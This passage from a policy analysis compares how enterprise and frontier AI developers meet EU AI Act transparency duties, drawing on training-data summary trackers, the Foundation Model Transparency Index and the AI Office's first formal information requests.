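about a third of what IBM used for its much smaller Granite 3.0 models. Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This would be a good reason for Meta to avoid the chapter, but it is an inference, and Kaplan didn't mention it. Nor would refusing to sign solve the problem, because Article 55 requires Meta to reduce systemic risks anyway.

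xAI objected publicly to the Copyright chapter, but its underlying reasons are not on record. By rejecting the chapter, xAI avoided promising to publish details of its crawlers and to handle rightsholders' complaints, both of which could help someone preparing a lawsuit. IBM, on the other hand, uses copyright in its marketing, and its Granite page contrasts the model family with "some models trained on pirated data". If IBM's description of its own data is accurate, the chapter would have been relatively easy for it to accept.

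## What companies and the regulator have done since

Enterprise vendors can meet much of the Code without publishing anything, so a vendor may have model documentation and a copyright policy even if neither appears on its website. The training-content summary is easier to check because the law requires every provider to publish one. The Code adds only a few public items for these vendors, such as contact details for documentation requests and information about web crawlers. No one seems to have published a survey of whether signatories provide them.

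### Training-content summaries

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin maintain the fullest record of the summaries, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker. By 2 December 2026 they had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that seemed to need one but for which they could find none. They grade each summary from A+ to F on "transparency" and again on "usefulness". According to the lab's *Methodology*, the first grade reflects whether the information is clear, accurate and consistent, and the second whether people such as rightsholders can act on it.

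| Company | Summaries found (transparency / usefulness) | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | None | Granite 4.0 H, 4.1, 4.1 Vision and 4.2 |
| ServiceNow | None | Apriel 1.5 15B Thinker |
| Cohere | Command A+ (C / C) | North Mini Code 1.0, North Micro Vision Instruct, Tiny Aya Base |
| WRITER | None | Palmyra X5 and X6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, Muse Image, Muse Glimmer (each C / D+) | None listed |
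| xAI | Grok 4.5 (C / C), Grok Voice Think Fast (C+ / C) | None listed |

Meta and xAI objected to the Code but have published summaries, while three of the four enterprise vendors that signed it apparently have not.

The right-hand column is less certain than the middle one. The researchers call their list of missing summaries preliminary and ask readers to send in any they have overlooked. WRITER probably has until August 2027 to publish the summary for one of its two models, Palmyra X5, because that model was already on the market in May 2025. It was WRITER's flagship at the time, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual study of how open AI developers are. IBM has to publish a summary for Granite despite the model's open licence, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover summaries. Unless the researchers missed a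 document or misjudged which models need one, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER have each failed to meet a duty that applies to them whether or not they signed the code.

Signing the Code doesn't seem to have made companies publish summaries sooner. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for signing and then releasing new models without meaningful summaries. A few months later, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) still could not find a summary from any of the major providers that had updated their models. The Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that xAI was late too. The number of published summaries had reached 39 by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, and had doubled by December. Some of the later growth reflects new models, but the timing suggests that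 the prospect of fines did more than signing the Code to make companies publish.

Many of the summaries are also thin. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so a publisher couldn't work out whether its pages were included. xAI's section on removing illegal content from Grok's training data did not mention child sexual abuse material. The researchers also complained that they had come across some of the summaries almost by accident.

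The grades don't closely match which companies signed the Code. Pleias, a French signatory, has A+ in both columns for its latest models, while Microsoft, also a signatory, has a D and an F for Phi-4. NVIDIA, which hasn't signed, has a B and a C+ for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, better than Cohere's grades. According to Maynard, who compares these documents on a personal website, xAI states in its Grok 4.5 summary that it has not signed the Code and honours opt-out signals directly. The first claim is imprecise, since xAI signed the safety chapter. A company can evidently fill in the Commission's template and make its own promise to rightsholders without accepting the Copyright chapter.

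### What IBM publishes voluntarily

IBM's apparent lack of a summary is odd, because it discloses much about its models in other ways. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes machine-readable files that record how IBM built Granite 4.0 and which datasets it used. A customer could use them to compare models or to block any that break its internal rules. IBM Research concedes that the files are not yet a full "bill of materials". IBM also cryptographically signs its Granite models so that customers can check that a download came from IBM.

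These may be more useful to a downstream provider than a completed Model Documentation Form, and the Code requires none of them if Granite has the open-source exemption. It is unclear whether they win customers. IBM Research cites a finding by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models take about 96% of the revenue from running AI models. Nagle doubted that standardised disclosures alone would persuade users to switch, since users of closed models already pay more for models whose contents they don't know.

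IBM is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist) reports that the accredited auditor Schellman examined the management system behind the Granite language models, including its policies, data practices and safeguards. The process took less than three months and, according to the article, found no failures to meet the standard. An outside audit is better evidence than a company's description of itself, but this one covers how IBM organises its work, not whether IBM follows the Code. If the Dublin researchers are right about Granite 4, IBM was missing a legally required document despite having a certified management system.

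### The Transparency Index

IBM correctly advertises that it ranked first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the Index's three editions. The 13 companies averaged 41.

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and companies could then contest the result or disclose more. The points are mostly for disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or that its training data is lawful.

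| Share of points earned | IBM (Granite 3.3) | Writer (Palmyra X5) | Meta (Llama 4) | xAI (Grok 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 100% | 58% | 33% | 0% |
| Properties of the data | 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Computing power and energy | 100% | 100% | 22% | 11% |
| Risks | 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Acceptable use policy | 80% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Total out of 100 | 95 | Low 70s | Low 30s | 14 |

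The totals for Writer and Meta are estimates based on the group averages that Wan and colleagues report. Writer came second overall, and xAI tied for last with Midjourney. The researchers don't name ServiceNow. Cohere scored near the average in 2023 but declined to take part this time. One company that declined, which the researchers don't identify, argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for enterprise-focused companies. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which counts against that argument.

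IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose both the computing power and the energy used in their final training runs, figures that the Code's form marks for the authorities only. They were also the only ones to disclose what their models cost to build, about $10 million for IBM and $7–8 million for Writer.

There are some reasons to be cautious about the Index scores. IBM earned its score with Granite 3.3, which it has since replaced. IBM, Writer and Meta wrote their own reports for the Index, while the researchers compiled xAI's from public sources. Companies that took part tended to score considerably higher, but participation can't be the whole explanation, because Meta took part and still scored badly. The Index is also not entirely independent of the Code, because Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Index and the Code's Transparency chapter.

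Signing the Code explains little of the gap between IBM and Writer on one side and Meta and xAI on the other. The companies and researchers prepared the reports in May and June 2025, before the final Code came out. The companies could still add disclosures in August and September, so signing may have had a small effect. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that IBM and Writer had improved markedly since 2024, while Meta had fallen by 29 points.

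Across all 13 companies, signatories scored only slightly higher than non-signatories. The type of business mattered more. On data, computing power and the other inputs to a model, the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest. One of them, AI21 Labs, scored 66 although it is not on the list of signatories, while Mistral signed and finished in the bottom three. It seems more likely that companies already used to documenting their models found the Code easy to sign than that the Code made them more open. An edition based on reports from after August 2025 would be a better test of whether signing changed anything.

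### The first formal requests

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it still describes these as its first tool of choice. The requests for information of 24 August were its first formal step. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* is the best account of them and is based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

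Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain to the AI Office how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. Virkkunen didn't name any recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had been contacted.

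Virkkunen said the Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had either not published a training-content summary or not answered informal requests about copyright. IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER would meet the first criterion if the Dublin tracker is right, but no reliable report identifies them as recipients. xAI fits it less well, because the researchers had found a Grok summary by 7 August.

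The AI Office sent its copyright questions to more companies than had signed the code. On 1 August the public list had 21 signatories plus xAI, so even if all of them received the questions, at least nine other companies did too. Nothing public shows that the AI Office spared signatories or treated them more gently than Meta or xAI. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This may have favoured signatories, who can meet the AI Office through the taskforce, but she didn't mention signing as a reason.

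Mätzler is a lawyer and partner at Prighter, which represents providers of general-purpose models, so he has seen the process first-hand but also has clients to advise and attract. He says supervision was "very cooperative" until August, when the requests showed that the AI Office expected companies to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

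If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. By early December 2026, there were no public reports that any provider had been fined or found to have broken the rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, are the only companies publicly known to have faced follow-up questions. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked them for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Signing therefore doesn't exempt a company from scrutiny when something goes wrong. But these questions concerned the most advanced models, so they are weak evidence of how the AI Office would treat a vendor of smaller ones.

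Business customers can now prompt such scrutiny themselves. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes a channel for downstream providers to report a model provider to the AI Office, along with a tool for whistleblowers. An insurer that never received its vendor's documentation could use the channel. The AI Office keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any customer has complained about an enterprise vendor.

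### The code on AI-generated content

In July 2026 Meta agreed to sign a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers the marking and labelling required under Article 50 of the AI Act for text, images and other material. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, took this as a sign that Meta, after opposing Europe's rules on ideological grounds, now saw the European approach as intelligent.

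Meta did sign the Code of Practice on Transparency. Markus Reinisch, its vice-president for public policy in Europe, confirmed the decision, and the European Commission's list of signatories, updated on 18 November, includes Meta. But De Biase's reading of the signature goes further than Meta's statement. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) presented the signature as a continuation of labelling work that Meta had announced in February 2024. He warned against "a growing array of different labels" and more regulatory complexity, and didn't mention the 2025 Code.

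The two codes cover different duties, so, as PPC Land points out, a company can reject one and accept the other without contradicting itself. Meta's signature shows that it is willing to sign an EU code when the contents suit it. But its 2025 refusal still stands, and Meta must still prove the same things to the AI Office because of it.

Cohere announced on 31 July that it had signed the section for providers. Cohere (2026) linked the decision to having signed the 2025 Code and to its work with the Signatory Taskforce, and again mentioned its business and public-sector customers in Europe. IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER and xAI are not among the 266 signatories on the November list. Judged by that list alone, Meta would look more committed to transparency than IBM, but the 2025 list and the Index suggest the opposite.
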